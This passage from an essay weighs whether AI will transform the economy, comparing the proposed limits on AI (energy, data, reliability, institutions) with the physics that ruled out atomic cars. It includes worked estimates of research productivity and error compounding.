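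Research on innovation gives the sceptics better evidence. Fisher and Severini cite a study from 2020 suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, research effort must then double every 13 years, which means growing by

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5 per cent a year.

The number of human researchers can't grow at that rate forever, but the number of AI agents might. The trend is therefore a reason to expect stagnation only if AI cannot do much of the research.

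theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a person can, and better. If it does, theahura considers it almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. But people can keep the work in which machines have the smallest advantage, as Simon pointed out in 1960, so the conclusion doesn't follow by definition. AI that could do everything would still undermine another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, that people will move to tasks nobody has automated yet.

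Sarma and colleagues suggest testing the engineering question by watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar problems or only improve on familiar ones. Such a test cannot show how quickly hospitals and law firms will reorganise.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden because they have to be right about all three questions. That is true of the strong forecast, which needs exponential progress to continue forever, but a weaker forecast needs only enough progress to reach a certain level of ability.

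### Shielding and the limits on AI

The argument against atomic cars was strong because it relied on physics rather than on a reference class. By 1946 physicists knew how much lead it took to halve the radiation and roughly how many halvings would protect a passenger. The weight of that much lead ruled out every design. The proposed limits on AI, by contrast, rest partly on measurement and partly on conjecture.

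| Limit | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | How much power data centres use | How much computing future AI will need, and how efficient chips will become |
| Data | Roughly how much good public text exists | Whether text and exercises made by machines can replace it |
| Reliability | How long a task AI can finish, and how often | Whether errors will become rare enough for unsupervised work |
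| Institutions | How long trials, approvals and past changes took | Whether organisations will move faster for AI |

Energy is the easiest limit to calculate. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which cannot continue for long without far more electricity. If a one-gigawatt data centre doubled its power use every year, after nine years it would need as much electricity as the United States now uses. This limits how long the trend can last, but not what AI can do, because better methods can get more from the same computing. AI companies can also buy more power stations, whereas the Air Force could not buy a thinner shield at any price. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in AI can partly fulfil itself in this way, as competitors rush to be first.

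Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The estimate has a wide margin, but it is a real measurement. Its importance is uncertain because models can also learn by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, which works in mathematics and programming. Other subjects have no automatic check, and a model trained repeatedly on its own output can get worse.

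Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and AI gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent of the time.

If errors are independent, an AI system that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Physicists could calculate how much lead it took to halve the radiation, but nobody knows what it takes to halve an AI system's errors. We have only a trend to go on. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that AI could complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months, and the pace may have increased since.

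Institutions are the best-documented source of delay and the most open to change. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Institutional rules can hold up a technology for decades, but a legislature can change them in a year, whereas it cannot change physical limits such as how materials absorb gamma rays.

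The need for shielding was a stronger argument against atomic cars than any of these limits is against AI ever transforming the economy. But most atomic forecasts failed because of limits that nobody had calculated beforehand. The nuclear rocket engine worked, but nobody paid for a mission that needed it, and reactors cost far more to build than Euratom's planners expected. AI already has paying customers, so a lack of demand is unlikely to stop it, but an unforeseen cost still could.
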